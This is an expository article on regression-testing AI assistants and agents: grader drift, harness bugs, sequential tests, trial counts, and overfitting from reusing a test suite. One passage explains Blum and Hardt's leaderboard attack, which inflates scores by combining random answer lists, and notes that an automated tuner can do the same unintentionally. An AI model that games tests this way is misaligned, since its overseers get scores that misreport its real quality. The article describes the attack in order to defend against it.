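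The team should also keep the grader's version, instructions and settings constant, and record them with every result. A dated model name may not be enough, because OpenAI seems to change the configuration behind such names often. Running an open model on the team's own machines avoids this problem.

An unchanged grader can still become less accurate, because changes in users' behaviour, the cases or the policy can reduce its agreement with the people whose standards it should apply. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". If the shop starts selling medicine, a grader calibrated on questions about shoes may score careless advice about medicines too highly. *PromptOps* proposes a separate component to decide when to recalibrate the grader.

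Measurements from 2026 suggest that graders agree with themselves much better than with their successors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), graders scored proposals for machine learning research. When the same grader scored the same proposals again, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.93 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini as graders of assistant answers and summaries. The two versions gave exactly the same score in 63% to 84% of cases, depending on the quality being scored. When Li kept the model and only made the instructions stricter, agreement with the original scores ranged from 26% to 78%. None of these figures show how often a grader agreed with people, which each team has to measure on its own cases.

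### When the grader changes

If the assistant's average score falls on Thursday, either the assistant has become worse or the grader has become stricter. Rolling back the assistant is the wrong response to a stricter grader.

Li's remedy is a fixed set of stored outputs, called anchors, that people have already labelled. The current grader rescores one anchor after every few live answers. An update to the assistant cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels shifts, the grader must have changed. Li raises the alarm using the same kind of growing stake that Richter and colleagues use to detect shifts in behaviour, which keeps false alarms rare however long the monitoring runs. If the alarms for the assistant and the grader go off within a set number of answers of each other, the program attributes the change to the grader, because the assistant's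 alarm is unreliable if the grader has changed.

In simulated streams of 1,200 answers, the monitor re-scored one of 200 anchors at every fifth position. It detected the switch to the newer Gemini grader in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the assistant, partly because the newer grader was more lenient and the monitor checked only for falling scores. The stricter instructions were a better test because they lowered the scores of an assistant that had not got worse. With those instructions, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries.

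The anchors have to be re-scored often enough to keep up with the rest of the monitoring. In an artificial test with only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, the program misclassified 48 of 60 grader changes as regressions in the assistant. The common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers in which nothing had changed.

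Sometimes a team replaces its grader on purpose, often because a newer model is available. Zhang and Yang found that a newer grader isn't predictably stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 caused a worse problem, because the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each score and could list the proposals' faults, so anyone reading the justifications would have thought it was working. On a smaller set of code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad, so a team can infer little about how a grader will do on one kind of task from its record on another.

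They propose an audit of about 200 calls to the new grader before it scores anything that matters. It uses anchors from the team's own field, some known to be good and some known to be flawed, and looks for three faults, starting with the most serious:

| Fault | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The grader no longer distinguishes good from bad | Over half the scores are identical, or good and flawed anchors score almost the same | Do not use it |
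| The ranking has changed | The two versions agree on the order less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Score everything again, or keep the old grader |
| All scores have moved up or down | More than 10% of the anchors change sides at the pass mark | Adjust the scores |

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing part of their data, so they are a starting point. Adjusting the scores also removes only part of the disagreement between versions. The audit recommended an adjustment for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, whose scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark for 33% of the proposals before the adjustment and 19% after it. A gate could therefore still change its verdict on about one case in five when the tested system had not changed.

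When the grader changes, the safest course is to keep the approved version's answers and have the new grader score them too. Suppose the old grader passed 80% of those answers, and the new grader passes 88% of them but only 84% of the updated version's. Judged by the same grader, the update has made the assistant worse by 4 percentage points. Comparing the old grader's 80% with the new grader's 84% would have made it look like an improvement.

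### When the test code regresses

The test harness is the code that runs the cases and turns raw outputs into scores. It is separate from the harness around the model. It changes too, and a bug in it can produce plausible but wrong scores without causing a crash. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) studied this problem with world models, which predict how a scene will develop and have uses in robotics and driving.

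Their tests came from IntPhys 2, a benchmark of 506 pairs of videos. One video in each pair shows a physically possible event, such as a barrier stopping a solid object, and the other shows an impossible one, such as the object passing through. The model passes if it scores the possible video as more plausible, so the oracle needs only the order of the two scores, not a correct value for either. Huo and colleagues ran each test under four settings that varied how much of the video the model used at a time. They sorted the tests by the number of settings under which the model was right, from four (a consistent pass) to none (a consistent failure), and treated two as inconclusive. A test regressed if the model now passed it under fewer settings than before.

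Researchers checking their code for V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, found that it had been averaging meaningless zeros into the scores. Fixing the bug raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%. A gate based only on accuracy would have accepted both versions of the code. But the fix changed the results of 11 tests, 8 of which went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting, or the reverse. Accuracy barely moved because the improvements and regressions almost cancelled out.

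A second, deliberate change altered how much earlier video the model could use. Accuracy, which was measured only on conclusive tests, rose by 2.6 points to 51.1% because the number of conclusive tests fell from 470 to 442. The number that the model got right also fell, from 228 to 226. Of all 506 tests, 214 changed category, 114 of them for the worse. Counting negative flips by majority verdict would have missed 43 of those regressions, mostly tests that the model had passed under all four settings and now passed under three.

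Both changes were in the test code, and the model's weights stayed the same. Huo and colleagues describe them as case studies of a single system, chosen after the fact, so they don't show how common such faults are. V-JEPA 2's accuracy on these videos was also close to chance, and a model that understood them better might have changed its verdicts less. In any test suite, though, if a gate leaves inconclusive tests out of its accuracy figure, an update can raise that figure by making difficult tests inconclusive. The gate should therefore count inconclusive tests as not passed.

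Huo and colleagues treat the test harness as part of the system under test. They give every revision of the harness its own version number, and their program will not combine results from different revisions. An operator can do the same by adding the test code and the grader's instructions to the files whose hashes trigger a test run when they change. When the test code or the instructions change, the operator should first rerun the suite on the approved version of the system. Any difference from the earlier results beyond the usual noise between runs then comes from the change to the test.

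## How can a test finish before the next change and still be trusted?

A test oracle checks individual outputs, but a gate has to pass or fail a whole version of the system. Because outputs vary at random, a trustworthy result takes many runs. The invoice agent from the first section has ten minutes between updates, so its operator has to work out how many runs are enough and how to fit them into that time.

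### One verdict on one update

Suppose the shop's assistant passes 90% of its trials before an update, where a trial is one run of one test case. The operator wants to catch a fall to 80%. The test can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a verdict of "regression" when the success rate is still 90%. A miss is a verdict of "no regression" when the rate has fallen to 80%. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss, the number of trials is approximately:

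*n* = [ (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

*p*₀ is the old success rate and *p*₁ is the lower rate the test should catch. The square roots measure how much the results of single trials vary. The two constants are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and 10% error rates. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the bracket is (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1, or about 10.06, and its square is about 101.

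This formula treats the old rate as known. If the operator has to measure both versions, each of them needs

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

| Fall in success rate | Trials if the old rate is known | Trials per version if both are measured |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 100 | about 215 |
| 90% to 87% | about 950 | about 1,930 |
| 90% to 89% | about 8,000 | about 16,100 |

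Small regressions take many trials to detect, and a fall one third the size takes roughly nine times as many. The trial counts in the table are another reason to keep an approved version. The operator can measure that version once, over thousands of runs, and then each check only has to measure the new version. An operator who always compares each update with the one before it never has a known baseline.

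Running both versions on the same cases also reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. If 5% of cases go from pass to fail and 2% go from fail to pass, running about 660 cases once on each version can reveal the 3-point fall in the pass rate.

Operators can choose the error rates. For payments to unfamiliar accounts, a miss is worse than a false alarm, so an operator might accept 10% false alarms and only 1% misses. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% would then take about 173 trials instead of 100.

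With too few trials, the evidence may not support either a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026), a technical report on regression tests for agents, therefore includes a third verdict, inconclusive. Its program computes a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true success rate in about 95% of such tests. An update passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. After 50 trials the range is about 79% to 96%, and after 100 it is about 83% to 95%, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 trials the lower end reaches 85.3%, and the update passes.

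Bhardwaj's gate sends inconclusive results to a person. That suits an agent that changes once a week, but nobody can review a large share of the invoice agent's 144 daily updates. The invoice agent's gate needs an automatic rule for inconclusive results, and the cautious rule is to keep the old version running while continuing to test the new one.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

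A fixed number of trials is wasteful if an update has broken half of the assistant's answers, which is obvious after a dozen. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that looks at the evidence after every trial and stops once there is enough of it. For 90% against 80%, with the same error rates as before, it works like this:

1. The score starts at 0.
2. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), about −0.118, because a pass is slightly less likely if the rate has fallen to 80%. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), which is ln 2 or about +0.693, because a failure is then twice as likely.
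3. If the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), about +2.89, the verdict is "regression". If it reaches ln(0.10/0.95), about −2.25, the verdict is "no regression". Between those limits, the program runs another trial.

The upper limit means that the results so far are 18 times as likely at a success rate of 80% as at 90%. Twenty straight passes bring the score to −2.36, and five straight failures bring it to +3.47, so either settles the matter. Almost six passes are needed to cancel one failure:

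| Failures so far | "No regression" after | "Regression" if they all fall within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 trials | – |
| 1 | 26 trials | – |
| 3 | 40 trials | – |
| 5 | 54 trials | 9 trials |
| 6 | 61 trials | 16 trials |

On average, the test takes about 54 trials whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as the fixed test. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 trials for the regressed agent, but the formula in the same report gives 53.) The test takes longest when the true rate is between those two. At about 85.5%, it averages about 80 trials, and a single test can run well past 100. An operator with a deadline therefore needs to cap the number of trials and report the result as "inconclusive" if the test reaches the cap.

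A "no regression" verdict only means that the results fit 90% much better than 80%. If the true rate had fallen to 87%, this test would still pass the update about three times in four. An operator who wants to detect a 3-point fall has to test 90% against 87% instead, which takes roughly 470 to 515 trials on average.

Wald's limits allow for repeated looks at the data, unlike those of an ordinary test. If an operator repeated an ordinary test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, far more than 5% of the results would be false alarms, because each look is another chance for an unlucky streak to produce a significant result. The same mistake caused most of the false alarms in Li's simulations of changing graders.

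In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) check the results after each batch of examples instead of after each example. They use a stricter significance threshold at every look, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks stays at 5%. The operator must set the maximum number of looks in advance. The program can also stop when the two versions are close enough to count as equivalent, or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely.

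Stopping a test once its score was known to within 2.5 points either way cut the cost by 80% on results from 206 models that process images and text. That precision is ample for detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, but a 3-point difference between two versions could easily be noise if both scores are that uncertain.

Being able to stop a test at any time can leave more comparisons undecided. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models that ranked next to each other on a version of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A rule that remains valid however often anyone checks the results left five of nine pairs undecided, compared with four for a single ordinary test on the same data. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, says that the savings from early stopping depend on how difficult the comparison is. Early stopping saves the most testing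 when an update is disastrous or changes almost nothing, and most rewrites of the invoice agent's memory probably change almost nothing.

When people have to judge the answers, paying them usually costs more than running the model. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a test for this case. A prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the change in accuracy. People label one prompt at a time, and the program bets on the results with growing stakes, much as in the test for behavioural shifts by Richter and colleagues. It stops when the evidence is strong enough to conclude that accuracy has improved by more than a tolerance, worsened by more than the tolerance, or changed by less. The chance of a wrong decision stays below the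 chosen level whenever the labelling stops.

When both versions give the same final answer, the difference in their scores is 0 and nobody has to label the answer. If an update changes 1.5% of the final answers, accuracy can't have moved by more than 1.5 points. That is within a tolerance of 2 points, so the update needs no labelling to pass.

For the other prompts, a grader predicts the outcome and helps choose which ones people should label. The usual method concentrates on prompts where the grader is unsure. Zhou and colleagues found that this can backfire. If the program rarely selects prompts that the grader is confident about, each label on such a prompt must carry a large weight, and a surprising one could wipe out the stake. The program therefore has to keep its bets small, so evidence builds up slowly even if no surprising label appears. The usual method needed more labels as the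 grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues' method gives each prompt a chance of being labeled that is at least proportional to how wrong the prediction could be, and it needed fewer labels in total than every other method they tried.

### Time, money and a copy that stands still

Sequential tests save money more reliably than they save time. Suppose the invoice agent's three-hour suite runs 90 two-minute trials one after another. With 90 copies of the agent running at once, it would finish in two minutes. Wald's test, run one trial at a time, would take 108 minutes on average, and the agent would have changed ten more times by then. Batches of 20 are a reasonable compromise. They should distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one in three or four rounds on average, or six to eight minutes, and usually cost less than running all 90 trials.

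Running trials in parallel can therefore bring a test within the ten minutes, but it has limits. Suppliers restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute. Each copy of the agent needs its own mock bank and its own set of invoices, or one trial will disturb another. And no suite can finish before its slowest case, so testing an agent on tasks that take hours will still take hours.

All the trials must also test the same version. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that the decision to stop can be invalid if the model drifts during the evaluation. The operator should therefore test a copy with updates switched off, as with probes.

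The trials also have to be independent. Bhardwaj points out that some suppliers cache their answers to identical requests, so 20 straight passes may be one passing answer returned 20 times.

### What AgentAssay saved

Bhardwaj estimates that a single regression check can cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 test cases, 100 trials of each, and $5 to $15 per trial. Those prices are for complex agents on expensive models. Bhardwaj's own experiments covered five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, and all 7,605 trials together cost $227, or about 3 cents each. Many agents therefore cost much less to test than the estimate. Long tasks on frontier models may cost more, because Bhardwaj's sample-size formula gives about 190 trials per case, not 100.

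Most of the cost comes from running enough trials to judge each case separately. Judging all 50 cases together would take about 100 trials and cost $500 to $1,500. But if one case fell from a 90% success rate to zero, the overall rate would drop by only 1.8 points, and a 100-trial test would almost certainly miss that drop.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues for an intermediate level, with one verdict for each "slice" of related cases. With five slices of ten cases, the same broken case would lower its slice's score by 9 points. That is close to the 10-point fall that 100 trials can detect, and testing all five slices would take 500 trials.

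Fewer verdicts also mean fewer false alarms. Fifty separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would average 2.5 false alarms on an unchanged agent. Bhardwaj corrects for this with stricter thresholds, the strictest being 0.1% for 50 cases. At that level, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 210 trials per case instead of 100.

The report claims large savings on these costs. Its main comparison used four models:

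| Method | Mean trials per check | Saving | Share of behavioural changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | – | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, with recorded runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The 78% saving is a best case. The sequential tests always took exactly 22 trials, as happens when every trial passes, and Bhardwaj confirms that the pass rate was 100% throughout. Testing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would save closer to half the trials.

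A behavioural fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two versions. A fingerprint gives more information about each run than a pass or fail result, and the test might detect that an agent still gets the right answer but in a slower and less direct way.

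But the comparison of 86% (79% elsewhere in the report) with 0% needs care, because no agent's pass rate had fallen and the pass/fail tests were right to find no regression. The fingerprints detected changes in behaviour that may have been harmless, and Bhardwaj leaves testing with deliberately introduced regressions to a later version of the paper. On this evidence, fingerprints would make a good trigger for a fuller test, but it is too early to let them decide whether an update goes live.

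The 100% saving comes from analysing runs that the agent has already recorded, at no further cost for the model. Recordings of the old version can show:

- which tools and situations the tests have covered;
- whether the old version ever broke a rule, such as the $200 refund limit;
- how a new grader or a new rule would judge past outputs.

Recordings can't show what a changed agent will do, because they came from the agent before the change. The report proves this in one of its theorems and lists regression tests among those that cannot run on recordings alone. Recordings can still supply the old version's half of the comparison, so that only the new version has to run. This saves about half of a regression check, and an operator with a known baseline already has that saving.

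Replaying old requests to the new version is useful, but each replay costs as much as any other live run. Replaying an agent's requests can also fail partway through. If the old assistant checked the refund policy before looking up the customer's order, and the updated one does these steps in reverse, the recorded tool replies no longer match its calls.

Bhardwaj also shortens Wald's test by giving it a head start based on earlier results. The error rates then hold only if the new version's success rate is close to the old one's, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

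### Running part of the suite

A test also finishes sooner if it covers fewer cases. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines this for an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. Its main benchmark has 519 questions, and one run takes about three hours. The study covers 574 runs over 52 days, an average of 11 runs and about 33 hours of testing a day. It used the first 287 runs to learn about the questions and the other 287 to check how well a subset of them predicts the score on the full benchmark.

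One study used a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a pass depends on the agent's ability minus the question's difficulty. To build a fixed subset of 200 questions, it sorted all the questions by difficulty, divided the list into 200 bands and took the middle question from each. In adaptive testing, the program repeatedly picks the question expected to give the most information about the agent's ability and updates its estimate of that ability. It then predicts the results of the questions it didn't ask. A more elaborate version estimates several abilities at once.

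| Method | Mean error with 100 questions | Mean error with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset, spread across difficulty | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |

Meta deployed the fixed subsets even though adaptive testing was more accurate. A fixed subset needs no program to choose each question based on the previous answer, so all the questions can run in parallel. Developers know the workload in advance, and because every run uses the same questions, they can check which ones have gone from right to wrong.

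The subset also worked on five other families of agents without adjustment, with a mean error of 1.47 points. A subset built from a single day's 14 runs did about as well as one built from four weeks of runs. This is encouraging for systems that change quickly, but She and Lin suggest that their agent may not have changed much during the study.

The study did not measure how often a partial run misses a regression or raises a false alarm, and it lists this among its limitations. Its figures suggest small regressions would be hard to detect. If the scores of two versions are each off by 1.4 points on average, in unrelated directions, a 3-point difference between them is weak evidence of a real change. Using the same questions for both versions should cancel some of the error, but the study doesn't report how much.

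A method can also predict the overall score well but be poor at finding regressions. She and Lin tested caching, which reuses the old result for any question that has been stable over the past week. Even when they reused only unanimous results, about 95 questions per run, the score was off by an average of 0.81 points, or about four questions, so some of the reused results had changed. When a question that has always passed starts to fail, caching misses the regression because it reuses the old pass.

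Adaptive testing has a related weakness, since the version that measures a single ability favours questions the system has about an even chance of passing. An approved assistant refuses to write malware nearly every time, so an adaptive test would seldom include that request. Cases that must always pass belong in every run, whatever method is used to pick the others.

*EarlyEval* (2026) saves time within each test case instead. It stops an agent partway through a task and predicts whether it would have succeeded, using clues such as the reference answer and past runs by other agents. This could help with tasks that take hours. But past runs may be a poor guide when an update has changed how the agent approaches tasks, which is when the operator most needs the result.

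### Choosing tests by what changed

Programmers can avoid running every test by using a tool that records which lines of code each test uses. When someone edits the function that calculates sales tax, for example, only the tests that use that function need to run. If the analysis is careful, the results of the skipped tests could not have changed, so programmers can run far fewer tests without missing anything.

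Running only the relevant tests depends on being able to trace which tests a change affects. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that repair code, reports that most of them skip this analysis and ask a language model which tests are relevant. If the model leaves out a relevant test, a regression gets through, and if it picks an irrelevant one, the system may discard a correct repair.

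A change to an AI system's learned parts often can't be traced to particular test cases. Every answer passes through the same network, so a change to its weights could affect any case. So could a change to the standing instructions, which the model reads with every request. Nobody would have guessed from the first section's edit, "keep answers short", that the cases about medicine warnings needed to run. She and Lin write that changes to their agent "do not directly identify affected benchmark questions".

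Some updates are easier to trace. If an employee corrects one page about delivery, the cases that retrieve that page are the obvious ones to run first. But selecting cases this way doesn't guarantee that every affected case is included. Adding a tool, for example, can affect cases that don't need it, because its description joins the list that the model reads every time, and some models choose tools partly by their position in that list.

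Muse and colleagues avoid the problem by running a few cases first. Their program divides the suite into slices of similar cases that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed. It runs a sample from each slice on the changed system and compares the logs with the old ones. For an agent that repairs software, the signals in these logs include which files it edited and how it moved between exploring the code, editing it and testing the result. A trained model uses these signals to predict the risk of failure. The program then prioritizes the slices where that risk has risen most.

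This ordering method found regressed slices sooner than a random order did, for every dataset and testing budget tried. However, it has been tested only on software repair, and a random order is a weak baseline. The method also doesn't show that any test is unnecessary, only which tests to run first.

### Fast, slow and nightly suites

The usual answer in software is to have several suites and run the quick one most often. Applied to an AI system, this might look as follows:

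| Suite | When it runs | Contents | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | At every update | Rules that must always hold, past failures, a few trials of the main tasks | Severe damage |
| Hours | Several times a day, and after an inconclusive quick test | A fixed subset of a few hundred cases | Falls of several points |
| Nightly | Once a day, and before a major release | The full suite, with repeated trials | Smaller falls, and falls in a single slice |

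Each source describes parts of this arrangement. Zhou's proposed frozen suite would fit the first layer. Meta lets its developers choose between subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark occasionally to check that the subset still predicts the full result, and choosing a new subset after any major change to the agent.

Bhardwaj suggests at most 30 trials per case for tests that run automatically whenever a developer changes something, and reserves larger, fixed samples for releases. Bhardwaj considers 30 trials adequate for detecting falls in the success rate of 15 percentage points or more, but that is a generous assessment. If an agent has a known success rate of 90% and the alarm is set at seven or more failures in 30 trials, only 2.6% of tests raise a false alarm, but a fall to 75% goes unnoticed in about 35% of tests. Lowering the threshold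 to six would cut the misses to about 20% and raise the false alarms to about 7%. The quick suite is meant to catch severe breakage. None of the layers of testing can sample failures that affect one request in 100,000, and all of them become less trustworthy as developers tune update after update to the same cases.

Testing in layers also makes it harder to trace a failure to one change. If the invoice agent fails its nightly test, any of the day's 144 rewrites could be the cause. If the operator has kept a copy of each version, a program can test the middle one, discard the half of the day that can't contain the fault, and repeat. This takes up to eight rounds, and each needs enough trials for a reliable verdict, because a wrong verdict in any round leads to the wrong rewrite. At 100 trials a round, the search takes up to 800 trials. If the success rate slipped a little with each of many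 rewrites, no single rewrite is at fault, and the operator has to go back to a version that was still good enough.

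## What happens when the same tests judge one update after another?

The calculations so far have treated each update as the first one run through the test suite. In practice, an operator writes a suite once and runs it on hundreds of updates, and people or programs use each result to decide what to change next. The system gradually adapts to those particular test cases, so its score can rise while it serves real users no better. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting to the test set.

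### How a pass or a fail leaks the answers

Suppose a program tries to improve the shop's assistant by testing 100 edits to its prompt on a suite of 400 cases, and none of the edits changes the assistant's true success rate of 80%. If the edits fail on different cases, their scores will vary by chance around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best of them will probably score about 85%. The program keeps that edit and starts its next round from it.

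A statistician can easily correct for 100 edits that somebody chose in advance. The correction is harder when each edit depends on earlier results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much such results can give away. They describe an attack on the kind of competition that the website Kaggle runs, in which teams submit answers to a set of questions and see only their scores. If every question has a yes or no answer, the attack works like this:

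1. The attacker submits many lists of random answers.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that score better than half and discards the rest.
3. For each question, the attacker's final answer is the one that most of the remaining lists give.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 500 random lists, a rough calculation puts the final list's score at about 58%. On new questions it would be right only half the time, since the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 questions, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final list scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

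The attack uses only whether each list scored above or below half, so a pass or fail result is enough. A program that keeps and combines whatever scored well does much the same thing, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### Counting the possible histories

An operator can compensate with a larger test suite. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate the required size. The ease.ml/ci system tests every new version of a model and reports to the developer only whether it passed. In the calculation, a label is a test case with a known right answer, *e* is the error tolerance (how far the measured accuracy may be from the true accuracy), and *d* is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict.

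For a single version, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that *n* labels are enough if

*n* = −ln *d* ÷ (2*e*²)

With *d* = 0.0001 and *e* = 0.05, that is 1,843 labels. If the suite judges *H* versions that the developer fixed in advance, the permitted risk for each verdict falls to *d*/*H*, which slightly raises the number of labels needed.

If the developer sees the results, the second version can depend on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second versions. There are four possible third versions, then eight, and *H* updates allow up to 2^*H* histories of passes and failures. Nobody knows beforehand which history will occur, so the suite has to be reliable for all of them. Each gets a share *d*/2^*H* of the risk, and the formula becomes

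*n* = (*H* ln 2 − ln *d*) ÷ (2*e*²)

The table shows the labels needed for 32 updates with *d* = 0.0001:

| Use of the suite | Labels at *e* = 0.05 | Labels at *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never sees the results | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| The developer sees a pass or fail each time | 6,279 | 156,955 |
| Every update gets a new suite | about 81,000 | about 2 million |

Reusing the suite therefore takes far fewer labels than writing a new one each time, even counting the extra labels needed to offset the leak. Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could supply 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 versions. At 2 seconds per label, that is a day's work for two to four engineers. Renggli and colleagues assumed a developer submits about one version a day, so 32 versions last about a month.

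A system that adapts quickly uses up its test suite much sooner. The formula implies that each further update requires ln 2 ÷ (2*e*²) labels, which is about 139 at a tolerance of 5 points and 3,466 at a tolerance of 1 point. At 2 seconds per label, that is just under 5 minutes or nearly 2 hours of labelling per update. The invoice agent, with 144 updates a day, would need about 20,000 new labels a day at the 5-point tolerance, or 11 hours of labelling. At the 1-point tolerance it would need about 499,000, enough to keep 35 people busy for eight hours a day. Two seconds is optimistic for anything harder than sorting pictures or short messages.

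These figures are for a gate that requires a minimum accuracy, such as 80%. A gate that requires the new version to beat the old one needs about four times as many labels, because errors in both measurements affect the comparison.

Testing can take fewer cases if successive versions are similar. When at most 10% of the answers change, the difference in accuracy varies less than the general formula assumes, and 32 visible verdicts at a tolerance of 1 point take about 67,000 test cases. Again, people only need to label the cases on which the two versions disagree. Renggli and colleagues estimate that this takes 2,188 labels per update, or three hours' work at 5 seconds each, but their figure covers only a single verdict. For 32 visible verdicts, up to 6,700 cases could need labels after one update.

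### Revealing less

The formula gives a sufficient number of labels, but fewer may be enough. It protects against a developer who exploits every verdict as well as possible. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, call this worst-case assumption the main limitation of the method. With 4,000 labels and 32 verdicts, the formula allows for an error of 6.3 points. The random-list attack would gain only about 2 points, although a cleverer attack might gain more.

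By the same counting argument, a suite needs fewer labels if fewer histories are possible. One option in ease.ml/ci is to replace the suite as soon as a version passes. Until then, the only possible history is a string of failures, so the developer learns almost nothing and 2,536 labels are enough for up to 32 versions. This works well if passes are rare, for example because the gate demands a 10-point improvement. Most updates to the invoice agent should pass, so its operator would do better to replace the suite after a failure.

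*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) extends this idea to a fixed number of failures. Suppose the operator retires the suite after 1,000 updates or 10 failures, whichever comes first. There are far fewer ways to place up to 10 failures among 1,000 updates than possible sequences of 1,000 passes and failures, so at a tolerance of 5 points the suite needs about 13,500 labels instead of 140,000. It could last the invoice agent a week, but if ten updates fail on the first day, the operator needs a new suite the next morning.

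Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new leaderboard score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many versions people submit. The number of labels needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than in proportion to it. In the random-list experiment, the final list's score under the Ladder stayed within the range expected by chance.

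This advantage appears only after roughly the first thousand submissions. Until then, the 2^*H* count requires fewer labels. For 10,000 submissions and a total tolerance of 10 points, Blum and Hardt's formula gives about 62,000 labels, against 347,000 for the 2^*H* count. The Ladder also changes the score only when a submission improves on earlier ones, which suits a competition better than a working assistant. An update that teaches the assistant the new refund period may leave its success rate at 90%. The Ladder would then repeat the old score, and the operator would not learn whether the update had done any damage.

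The protection also weakens if one competitor uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A supplier could weaken the protection in a similar way by tuning a separate copy of an agent for each of 1,000 customers against one suite, if the copies share what they learn.

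Dwork and colleagues' better-known method, Thresholdout, keeps a hidden test set reusable by pairing it with a practice set that the developer can study freely. When the developer asks how well a version does, the program compares the version's average scores on the two sets. If they agree to within a threshold, such as 1 point plus a little random noise, the program reports the practice score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they disagree, the version has overfitted to the practice set, and the program reports the hidden set's score with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

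The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. It lets the number of questions grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and *d* = 0.0001, the theorem requires more than 100 million labels. An operator can still answer from the practice set whenever possible, but can't use the theorem to decide how large a suite should be.

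### A chain of acceptable updates

Quality can also decline when every update gets fresh test cases. Some drug trials test whether a new drug is at most a small margin worse than the current one. If each successful drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the drugs can get gradually worse without any trial failing. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates an automatic rule that decides whether to approve each successive update to diagnostic software. It measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises.

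In their first simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end, and specificity was almost the same:

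| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Allow no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
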